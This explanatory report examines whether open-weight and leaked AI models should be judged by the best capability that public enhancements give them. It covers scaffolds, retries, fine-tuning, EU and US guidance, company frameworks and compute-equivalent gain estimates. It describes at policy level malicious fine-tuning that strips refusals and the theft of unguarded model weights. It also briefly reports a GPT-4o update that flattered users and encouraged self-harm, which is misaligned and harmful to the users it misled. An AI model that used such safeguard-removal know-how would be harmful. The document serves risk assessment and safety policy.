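# Whether open-weight and leaked AI models can be treated as having the capability of their best public post-training enhancements

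## What the assumption says

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Some companies keep the weights private, run the model on their own computers and let customers send it requests. Others release an *open-weight model*, publishing the weights so that anyone may download, run and modify it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, describes such a model as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

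A model counts as "open-weight" if its weights are released, which is a weaker requirement than "open source". Most such releases leave out the training data and training software, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A developer can also combine open and closed releases. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, gives the example of an open base model with a closed consumer product built on it.

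Nobody can undo a release of weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because those copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

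An open-weight model is hard to assess because whoever holds the weights can give it tools, wrap software around it, let it try many times or train it further, and any of these may make it more capable. An assessor therefore has to decide which version of the model to judge. One option, the assumption examined here, is to credit the model with the best result that publicly known additions could give it. The assumption also covers leaked models, whose weights left the developer's control without its consent. In a preliminary write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel say that assessments of both open-weight and leaked models have to allow for additions, because a system built on a fixed base model grows more capable as people add to it.

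### The kinds of enhancement

A *post-training enhancement* (or *enhancement*) is any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sort these techniques into five overlapping kinds. The example of a user who wants a code-writing model to fix a faulty program that sorts a library's catalogue can illustrate all five.

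With nothing added, the model reads the complaint and writes a correction without running the program. A *tool* such as a terminal lets it run the program and read the error message. Davidson and colleagues' examples of tools include WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to look things up with a web browser. *Prompting* changes only the input text, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step or showing it a similar fault and its repair. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and work in steps. Here it would pass the model's commands to the terminal, return the output and keep a list of failed repairs.

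Then there is *choosing among several attempts*, where a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that the model, with its terminal and scaffold, repairs the program in 3 of 12 separate runs (an invented figure). One run then succeeds a quarter of the time. The standard formula, which Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, also use, gives the chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn from such a record succeeds:

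pass@k = 1 − (ways to draw k runs that all fail) ÷ (ways to draw any k runs)

For four runs this is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%, and for eight it is about 98%. The improvement comes only from using more computing time, since the model itself hasn't changed, and each further attempt adds less than the one before. To benefit from the extra attempts, the user needs some way to tell which one worked, which Wei and colleagues call a verifier. Good automatic tests serve this purpose for a program, but an essay has no built-in equivalent.

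The last kind is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Davidson and colleagues name this category after the data, because much of the ingenuity goes into producing good examples. The user could collect the repairs that passed the tests and train the model on them, so that it needs fewer attempts to fix the next fault. *Malicious fine-tuning* is fine-tuning meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or do better at harmful tasks, whether an attacker or a tester does it. *Elicitation* is the whole effort to get the best performance a model can give on a task.

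### The formula

Let C(m, e, b) be the success rate of model *m* on some fixed set of tasks, with enhancements *e* and budget *b*. Let E(t) be the set of all enhancements public at time *t*, counting workable combinations as members and also counting "no enhancement at all". The assumption credits the model with

C*(m, b, t) = the maximum of C(m, e, b) over all e in E(t)

The credited figure can never be lower than the bare model's score, because the set includes "no enhancement". If the budget and tasks are fixed, the figure also can't fall over time, because published techniques stay public. It can rise while the weights remain unchanged since release, which is Eli and Joel's point.

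The maximum also applies only to a particular set of tasks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translator, did much better on arithmetic and factual questions, but Davidson and colleagues note that it showed no significant gain in translation.

The budget is usually specified too loosely. It should state when the computing effort is spent and in what unit it is measured. Wei and colleagues distinguish *adaptation-time* compute, which goes into improving the system beforehand, from *deployment-time* compute, which goes into running it on the task. Fine-tuning uses mostly adaptation-time compute, while retries use deployment-time compute, so the best enhancement for someone with one program to repair may be a poor choice for someone with ten thousand. As for the unit, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives every model the same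 allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, but an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A comparison of these models can therefore hold either tokens or spending equal, but not both.

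Tse and colleagues come close to stating the assumption. They want assessors to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. But nobody measures that envelope, because a test gives C(m, e, b) only for the few enhancements that the testers tried, and the maximum may lie anywhere above that. Tse and colleagues describe tests on deliberately modified models as giving "tighter upper bounds", but such tests actually raise the lower bound. AISI expects that its figures slightly understate the open models, because it did not pursue elicitation specific to them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers list their simple browser and terminal scaffolds among the reasons why they may have underestimated the models' capability. According to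 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

The maximum is over enhancements to a given model, not over models. If a new scaffold brings the strongest closed model to 80% on some set of coding tasks, a weaker open-weight model should get credit for whatever it would score inside that scaffold, not for 80%. That score may be 60%, or no higher than its score without the scaffold.

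### Three versions of the assumption

How much the assumption claims depends on what goes into E(t).

In the *demonstrated* version, the set includes only enhancements that someone has already shown to work on this model. If a published experiment put the library-catalogue model in a scaffold with four retries and it reached 75%, then 75% counts as the model's score. This version is more a rule about which measurement to use than an assumption. Its weakness is that a newly released model has almost no measurements.

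The *transferred* version includes enhancements that have worked on any model. The assessor must therefore estimate C(m, e, b) from results on other models when nobody has run that combination. Most of the dispute is about this version, because on the day a model is released, the only evidence is usually from other models.

The *forecast* version adds enhancements that people will probably find within a stated period. If that period is the next twelve months, it replaces E(t) with a guess at E(t + 12 months). Looking ahead makes sense because a release is permanent. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one they currently consider hazardous, to leave room for future enhancements. Without a stated period, the forecast version would be meaningless, because over an unlimited future almost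 any model might be credited with almost any capability.

Each set contains the one before it, so from the demonstrated version to the forecast one, the credited figure stays the same or rises, while less and less evidence supports it.

### Four premises

1. *Enhancements transfer between models.* This is not automatic. Davidson and colleagues report that many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough; the smaller versions of GPT-3 gained little from solved examples in the prompt, while the larger ones gained a good deal. A scaffold that relies on a model to learn from its own error messages is useless to a model that cannot.

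2. *Enhancements combine.* Suppose that a terminal alone takes the coding model from 10% to 25%, and that a prompt asking for a plan does the same. Together they might give 40%, if the gains simply add. They might give 25%, if both cure the same mistakes, or less than that if the model now spends its budget on writing plans. Researchers have certainly stacked enhancements with success, but Davidson and colleagues leave open how much a full stack adds up to, and Eli and Joel put the same question near the top of their list for experiments.

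3. *Users can find and afford them.* *Beyond Release* (2025) draws a distinction between what a developer makes available and what people can in practice access. Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of user: ordinary users who run what others have packaged, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. The top tiers can do work that the bottom ones cannot, but they can also publish the result, and then an ordinary user only has to download it. That shortcut has a limit. Modified weights travel freely and hardware does not, so for the largest models, which take substantial computing power merely to run, the cost stays with every user.

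4. *Copying is quick.* The formula raises a model's credit on the day a technique becomes public. In reality somebody has to notice the technique, adapt it to this model and get it working. If that takes a week, the formula is a fair description of the present. If it takes two years, the formula describes a future in which the model may no longer matter much to anyone.

The demonstrated version needs only the premises about cost and copying, because someone has already made the enhancement work on the model in question. The transferred version needs all four premises, and the forecast version needs all four plus a prediction about future research.

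### How a leak differs from a release

A developer that publishes a model normally wants people to use it, so along with the weights it supplies the files that convert text into the codes the model reads, the exact format for marking who is speaking in a conversation, instructions, and often support in the common software for running models. A thief may get only the weights. Much of the rest can be replaced with effort, but until then the model may run badly or not at all, so part of the budget *b* goes to reaching the point where a user of a published model starts. A large closed model may also depend on serving software that its developer wrote for its own data centres.

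If the stolen copy of a model is a "helpful-only" variant, the thief also has no refusals to train away. Laboratories keep these variants for internal testing, without the guardrails of the public product, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious insider could hand weights to a foreign government.

Open-weight and leaked models also differ in how they have been tested. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned the model and measured the result. A developer that never plans to release a model's weights has less reason to do this. Tse and colleagues accept that an assessor can judge a closed model *as deployed*, with its refusal training and monitoring in place. Once the weights leak, that assessment no longer describes the system the thief is using, and there may be no test of a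 modified version to replace it. How much evidence is missing depends on how the model was used before the leak. If it was on sale, customers will have tried it with many tools, prompts and scaffolds, so there is plenty of public evidence for the demonstrated version of the assumption to draw on, except about fine-tuning. If the model was only used internally, there is no public evidence of what enhancements can do for it.

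The effect of a leak also depends on who ends up with the weights. A leak that spreads across the internet, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, soon resembles a release. If a single thief keeps the weights, the thief has to do all the adapting without an outside community's help.

### What a model can do and what an attacker achieves

C(m, e, b) is a success rate under test conditions and leaves out the person using the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Zhang (2026) proposes that assessors specify six attributes of an attacker before they run any evaluation: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and the time the attacker is prepared to spend. Two groups with the same weights and scaffold can differ on all six. *b* can account for some of that difference but not much of the rest, such as whether anyone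 in the group can recognise a wrong answer.

The setting can also remove the benefit of an enhancement. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an agent can reset from those where the effects of its actions persist. On a private copy of the library's program, the coding model can fail three times and succeed on the fourth, so the 75% figure applies. On the live catalogue, a bad repair deletes records, so the model gets one attempt and the 25% figure applies, even though the weights, scaffold and published technique are the same. Tests tend to resemble the private copy. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert.

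Only *marginal risk* counts against a model's release, meaning the risk that the release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model may have a very high C* and still add little risk if an older open-weight model does nearly as well with the same terminal and four retries.

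## Why risk assessments adopt the assumption, and the objections

The first reason to credit a model with its best public enhancements is that nobody can recall released weights. A developer can still take the file down, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists this as a measure because halting downloads slows a model's spread. The institute also suggests that the developer publish a safer replacement so that the hazardous model becomes obsolete sooner. Neither step affects the copies people already have.

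The developer can't monitor or restrict what people do with those copies either. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers sees the requests and can check who its customers are, close their accounts and filter content. The developer of an open-weight model can supply the same filters, but they are separate software that users can delete. Casper and colleagues point out that even platforms such as Hugging Face, where people publish modified models, have trouble finding the ones that break their rules. A law against some use of a model may deter people, but the authorities can't enforce it against uses they don't know about.

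Any lasting protection would therefore have to be in the weights themselves, and so far such protection is weak. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best models trained to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent researchers attack them. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that leaving hazardous material out of the training data could be over ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. But an enhancement can get around this filtering. In an experiment Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper, so a search tool may restore some of what filtering removed.

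Enhancement techniques keep improving after a model is released. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, whereas outsiders can work on a released model for years. Testers also try only some of the techniques available at the time. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability. Five gave the model repeated attempts, but none imitated an attacker who rewrites the prompt after a failure, trains the model on its own successes or revises the scaffold. Testing a model as released therefore gives only a lower bound on the capability people will eventually get from it.

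This conclusion is weaker than the assumption, because a lower bound doesn't show that the model can match the best result that public techniques might give it. To get from one to the other, an assessor has to judge which error is worse. Overestimating a model may delay its release by some months, whereas underestimating it may lead to a release that the developer can't take back. It therefore makes sense to lean towards overestimating, but how far also depends on how large the gains from enhancement usually are and how much harm a delay does.

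The same reasoning applies to protecting weights from theft. A theft is as permanent as a release, so a developer deciding how well to guard a model should consider how capable a thief could later make it.

### What the European and American texts require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool. Following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

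Appendix 3.2 of the Code deals with elicitation. A signatory must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, for example by adjusting computing effort, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning. The appendix sets two minimum standards:

- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are assessing. A scenario about a lone novice therefore calls for less than one about a state.
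- Testers must match the way people are likely to use the model. This includes scaffolds and tools already in use with *similar* models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

The requirement about similar models is close to the transferred version of the assumption, but it means testers have to run the borrowed scaffold on the new model, whereas the transferred version lets them estimate the result.

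Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires a safety margin for capability improvements after the assessment and for the chance that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what period it should cover. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

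The developer of a closed model can act on an update, but for an open-weight model, the update may show that the risk is no longer acceptable when the developer has few ways left to respond. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling the model among the remedies, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Nearly all the precaution therefore has to be built into the safety margin before release.

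The American counterpart is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It is voluntary and apparently still a draft. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, published the second draft after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the second consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final version.

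Under Practice 4.1 of the draft, evaluators should use prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to raise the model's score as high as they can. If a threat actor could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for that gap when they interpret the result. Practice 5.3 recommends a "margin of safety", which can cover what attackers learn after deployment about augmenting the model. The margin should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. This amounts to the forecast version of the assumption, though the draft again gives no time period for the forecast.

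AI 800-1 sets no single level of resources for the attacker. Before training a model, the developer draws up *threat profiles*, each specifying an actor, a harmful task and how the model would help. A criminal organisation and a state get separate profiles even if they want the same capability.

### Company frameworks

The large developers have their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the rules in force in November 2025.

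Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, assumed a technically expert adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. These assumptions are compatible because the expert who improves an open-weight model need not be the person who misuses it. The framework calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time. Because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, it treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound and accounts for that uncertainty when judging the model.

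Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 of May 2025, required testers to account for the possible theft of model weights and to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the model might improve through further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite, according to its policy page. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of Anthropic's practice under the older version. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company varied the token limits on hacking tasks and reported results over five attempts on some questions about weapons.

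Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) bases its first threshold for weapons risks on how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources. Testers equip the model with scaffolds so that it resembles the systems people are likely to build with it. The framework also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model can cross a dangerous level between rounds of tests.

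Meta has released more powerful open-weight models than the other three companies, so its rules matter most here. Under its Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025), testers give the model the tools and scaffolds that the threat actor in a scenario could currently find. The threshold also depends on whether the model would *uniquely* enable the scenario, which requires comparing it with existing tools.

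Few developers test open-weight models to this standard. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Such tests are rare partly because there is no settled method for them. One of the 16 open technical problems in their paper is deciding which modifications to include when estimating the worst case. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although merging models, deleting parts of a model or storing its weights less precisely can also weaken its safeguards. Even a fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the choice of data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and trying every combination would be too expensive.

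The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless puts such testing near the top of its list of measures. The list also covers tamper-resistant training, ways of tracing copies, content filters, documentation, checks on customers, staged release and not releasing a high-risk model's weights. The institute's researchers consider the most important measures to be curating the training data, which reduces the risk, and "full-access audits", which measure it. In these audits, testers may modify the model as well as send it requests. The rankings are the researchers' best guesses.

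### California's attempt to assign responsibility

It is not obvious who should be responsible when an enhancement by someone other than the developer makes a model dangerous. California's legislature tried to settle this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Wei and colleagues note that the bill treated models fine-tuned with no more than a set amount of computing power as "covered model derivatives", subject to the same rules as the original.

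The bill's final text set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. A model fine-tuned with less computing still counted as a derivative of the original developer's model, as did a copy combined with other software, such as a scaffold. Anyone who used at least that much computing, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have legally created a new model and taken on a developer's duties. The bill thus made the original developer responsible for inexpensive enhancements to its model.

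This division is sensible if developers can foresee cheap additions better than expensive ones. It did not require anyone to assume that a derivative performed as well as public techniques might allow. The underlying question still matters without the bill because, as Wei and colleagues point out, American liability law may already require developers to consider foreseeable modifications.

### Stacked worst cases

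An assessor who assumes a determined expert with the best scaffold, the best fine-tuning and a large budget may be describing a user who does not exist. Suppose that causing some harm requires the right scaffold, suitable training data, enough hardware, relevant expertise and the intention to do it, and that each of the five is met by one user in ten (an invented figure). If the five are independent, only one user in 100,000 meets them all.

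But if a million people use the model, ten of them still meet all five conditions. The conditions also aren't independent. A group that can pay for hardware can usually pay for specialists, and anyone who publishes a ready-made package gives every user both the scaffold and the training. So a low probability per person gives little reassurance when everyone can get the weights.

The objection succeeds against an assessor who never specifies the attacker. An assessor can avoid it by choosing the actor first, then taking the maximum only over enhancements that this actor could find, afford and operate. For a novice, that excludes an expensive training run until somebody publishes the trained weights. At least as written, both the Code and AI 800-1 take this approach. In terms of the earlier formula, they restrict the set E(t) and the budget *b* before looking for the highest score.

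Another version of the objection is that even an accurate C* would be a poor estimate of harm, whichever enhancements it includes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm usually depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier. An attack may need laboratory equipment, a way to distribute a substance or access to controlled materials, and existing controls may affect the outcome far more than the model does. Inexpensive benchmarks can also suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests fail to confirm. This is a reason not to treat the credited score as a probability of disaster, but it doesn't make the unmodified model's score any more accurate.

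### Absolute and marginal risk

Another objection is that assessors should judge an open model by how much it adds to existing risk, not by its capability, however well measured. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for this approach and sets out a framework with six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of additional risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper applies the framework to earlier studies of misuse and finds that most skipped some steps. For example, a study might show that a model can supply dangerous information but not check whether a search engine supplies it too.

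Regulators have partly accepted the point. AI 800-1 applies only to the additional or novel misuse risk a model introduces. The European Commission's Code exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

A marginal comparison still needs the assumption, for both the new model and the existing models it is compared with. In an invented example, a new model solves 40% of a set of tasks as released and 70% with the best public enhancements, while an older open-weight model solves 35% as released and 66% with the same enhancements. The new model adds 4 percentage points to what attackers can do, but an assessor who enhances only the new model will report that it adds 35. OpenAI's gpt-oss test had a mild form of this problem, since its researchers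 did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models and acknowledged that they were underestimating those models' capabilities.

The reply to the marginal view is that small additions accumulate. Suppose regulators accept any release that adds less than 5 percentage points to the capability of the best existing open-weight model. If that model solves 20% of the tasks and ten successive releases each add 4 points, attackers end up with a model that solves 60%, even though every release followed the rule. The baseline never falls, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. It can even rise between releases, because new enhancements improve models that are already public, which makes the next release look less significant.

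The obvious defence is to use a fixed ceiling alongside the comparison. The Code requires capability tiers for the main risks it names, including weapons and cyberattacks, and at least one tier must be above the model under assessment. Developers can disregard minor capability increases over a "safe reference model" if those increases don't materially raise the risk, but the reference model must have gone through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. This makes it harder for a developer to build a long chain of models that nobody has fully assessed.

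Once an enhanced open-weight model has passed a ceiling on absolute capability, blocking another model of the same ability prevents very little. If one developer ignores the ceiling, its release also raises the baseline for everyone else. Absolute capability is therefore the better guide to whether the models already in circulation are dangerous, while marginal capability is the better guide to what blocking one more release would achieve. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, but gave the marginal comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. The same fact could instead justify giving absolute capability more weight, since a series of small increases is harder to stop when the developer can't intervene later.

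### The benefits of release

Crediting a model with its enhancements only when assessing misuse is also one-sided. The same scaffold that helps an intruder find a flaw in a program helps the program's owner repair it. The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" and credits them with greater transparency, wider testing for flaws and less concentrated markets. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add that open models spread decisions about acceptable AI behaviour among more people.

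The assumption is an estimate of capability, so benefits belong in the later decision about what to do, but in practice they can be left out. Measure 4.1 of the Code covers how developers should judge whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't require them to weigh it against the benefits of release. AI 800-1 gives developers more room to consider benefits. They can take into account the costs and benefits of protective measures, and may tolerate more risk as the expected benefits grow. Neither text calls for an estimate of what enhancements will do for legitimate users, although it would rest on the same evidence about transfer and cost as the estimate for attackers.

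Releasing a model in stages can preserve some of the benefits while developers gather evidence. AI 800-1 suggests offering a model as an online service before publishing its weights, so that the developer can see what people build with it and still change its plans. Casper and colleagues also discuss letting users run most of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. However, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how much that would cost for a large model.

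## Estimates of enhancement gains from published results

An assessor needs to know roughly how much enhancements usually add before crediting a model with ones that nobody has tried on it. Published results are hard to compare because each paper tests its own technique on its own benchmark, and ten extra points on a maths test don't represent the same improvement as ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a single unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. They took their figures from other researchers' papers about GPT-3 and its contemporaries rather than running experiments, so in 2026 the figures are best treated as historical estimates.

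### From a test score to a multiple of compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute the model would have needed to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Training a series of large models just to find C′ would be very expensive, but many papers already test a technique on several sizes of the same model. If a small model with the enhancement outscores a large one without it, C′ must be at least the large model's training compute. Dividing that compute by the small model's training compute then gives a lower bound on the gain.

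In 2022, researchers tested chain-of-thought prompting on Google's PaLM model by showing it a few problems with the reasoning written out, so that it would write out its own reasoning before answering. On two sets of maths word problems, this improved the version with 62 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9 (540 ÷ 62). The prompt required no training, but the longer answers took up to ten times as much compute to produce.

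Where no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues fit a curve. LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, scored 39 points higher than an earlier scaffold, ReAct, on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4, trained with an estimated ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same questions. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues fit this curve to only two data points and call the result very uncertain.

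The table gives one of their estimates for each of the five kinds of enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 on two maths benchmarks | none | up to 10 |
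| Scaffolds | LATS | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among attempts | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning data | The model trains on its own checked solutions to coding puzzles | over 22 on coding | about 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that actors with few resources could use such enhancements to improve general-purpose models.

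These costs leave out human labour, which can be substantial. To train one verifier, people judged 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. At five seconds a step, that would take more than 1,000 hours.

### Gains that multiply and gains that overlap

Suppose one enhancement has a gain of 5 and another has a gain of 4. If they are independent, meaning the second helps just as much when a model already has the first, their combined gain is 5 × 4 = 20. If both fix the same weakness, the combined gain may be only 5.

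Multiplying gains in compute can be equivalent to adding points on a benchmark. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, a fivefold gain adds 10.5 points and a fourfold gain adds 9. Combined, they make a twentyfold gain, which adds 19.5 points.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements that serve the same task yields much less than the product of their separate gains. The largest gains in their survey did come from combinations. For example, giving GPT-3 a web browser and letting it choose among several answers produced a gain of over 220 on a test of truthfulness. But they doubt each of these large estimates, and few of the papers they found measured enhancements both separately and together.

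The most detailed record in the survey is for AlphaCode, a code-writing model to which its developers added six techniques in turn. The version with a billion parameters solved 6.7% of problems at first, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% after each addition. The score fell slightly after three of the six additions, though such small drops may be noise. With all six techniques, a version with 300 million parameters solved 7.5%, beating the plain larger version, which had taken about six times as much compute to train. Together, the techniques therefore had a gain of at least 6. Several single techniques achieved more elsewhere, but AlphaCode's starting point was already sophisticated.

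### A forecast for released and stolen models

The forecast version of the assumption depends on how much a released or leaked model will improve as people apply later techniques to it. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024), the SaferAI write-up mentioned earlier, estimates this using compute-equivalent gains.

They first adjusted the published gains to an imaginary "average task". Web browsing, for example, had a gain of about 20 on question answering, but they counted it as 8 because it helps less with other work. They then discounted for overlap, first within each kind of enhancement and then between kinds. For the second discount, they ranked the kinds by gain and multiplied the gains together, raising the second-largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on, so gains of 5 and 4 combine to 5 × 4^0.6, or about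 11.5.

Lifland and his co-authors chose 0.6 largely by judgement, and the combined gain depends heavily on it. By late 2023 their running totals were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among attempts, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. In their formula, these figures produce a combined gain of about 45,000. With 0.3 in place of 0.6 the result is about 1,200, with 0.8 about 2.4 million, and with full independence over 800 million.

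Their central estimate was that enhancements multiplied effective training compute by ten each year, but exponents from 0.3 to 0.8 gave annual growth of about fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the estimate too seriously.

They had one measurement of how two enhancements combine. On the fact-combining questions, they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the 1,600 expected if the two were independent. But they calculated the 400 from a 39-point difference that Davidson and colleagues had interpreted as LATS's lead over ReAct, not over a bare model. The apparent independence may therefore result partly from how they lined up the scores.

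Lifland and colleagues also expected returns to diminish on any fixed model. They argued that no set of enhancements would realistically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. A trend drawn from successive models can hide this limit, because researchers keep moving to larger models that respond better to new techniques. The trend also includes rising spending on enhancements, so it overstates what a user with a fixed budget would gain. On the other hand, the survey missed some techniques, and Lifland and colleagues guessed that these errors roughly cancelled out.

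They concluded mainly that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments that test different combinations of enhancements on the same base model, preferably using benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. They also recommended tracking raw scores instead of converting them into compute. Wei and colleagues have since measured some combinations in a hacking agent.

### Why the figures may mislead

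Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. Their estimates usually use the highest gain when a paper has several valid pairs of models for one benchmark. This is reasonable for lower bounds, but it can select the model size at which the technique happened to work best.

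The chain-of-thought estimate depends heavily on the comparison model. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier to outperform. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain on seven benchmarks was only between 1.2 and 2, partly because those tasks involved less mathematics. On an eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems, the prompt raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would imply that the prompt did great harm. The formula failed because, without the prompt, the largest model scored lower than a smaller one.

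A large gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a task. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 when human judges compared the answers, but no gain on many language benchmarks. The fine-tuning had optimised for exactly what the judges preferred, while making the original model larger barely improved its ratings. For tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as taking actions on the internet, the gain can't be expressed as training compute, because no amount of training gives a model an internet connection.

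Gains also vary with model size, and larger models don't always benefit more. Lifland and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 benefited less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in initial training, treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed multiplier. Assessors would need a similar function to estimate how much an enhancement measured in 2022 would improve a much larger model.

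### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

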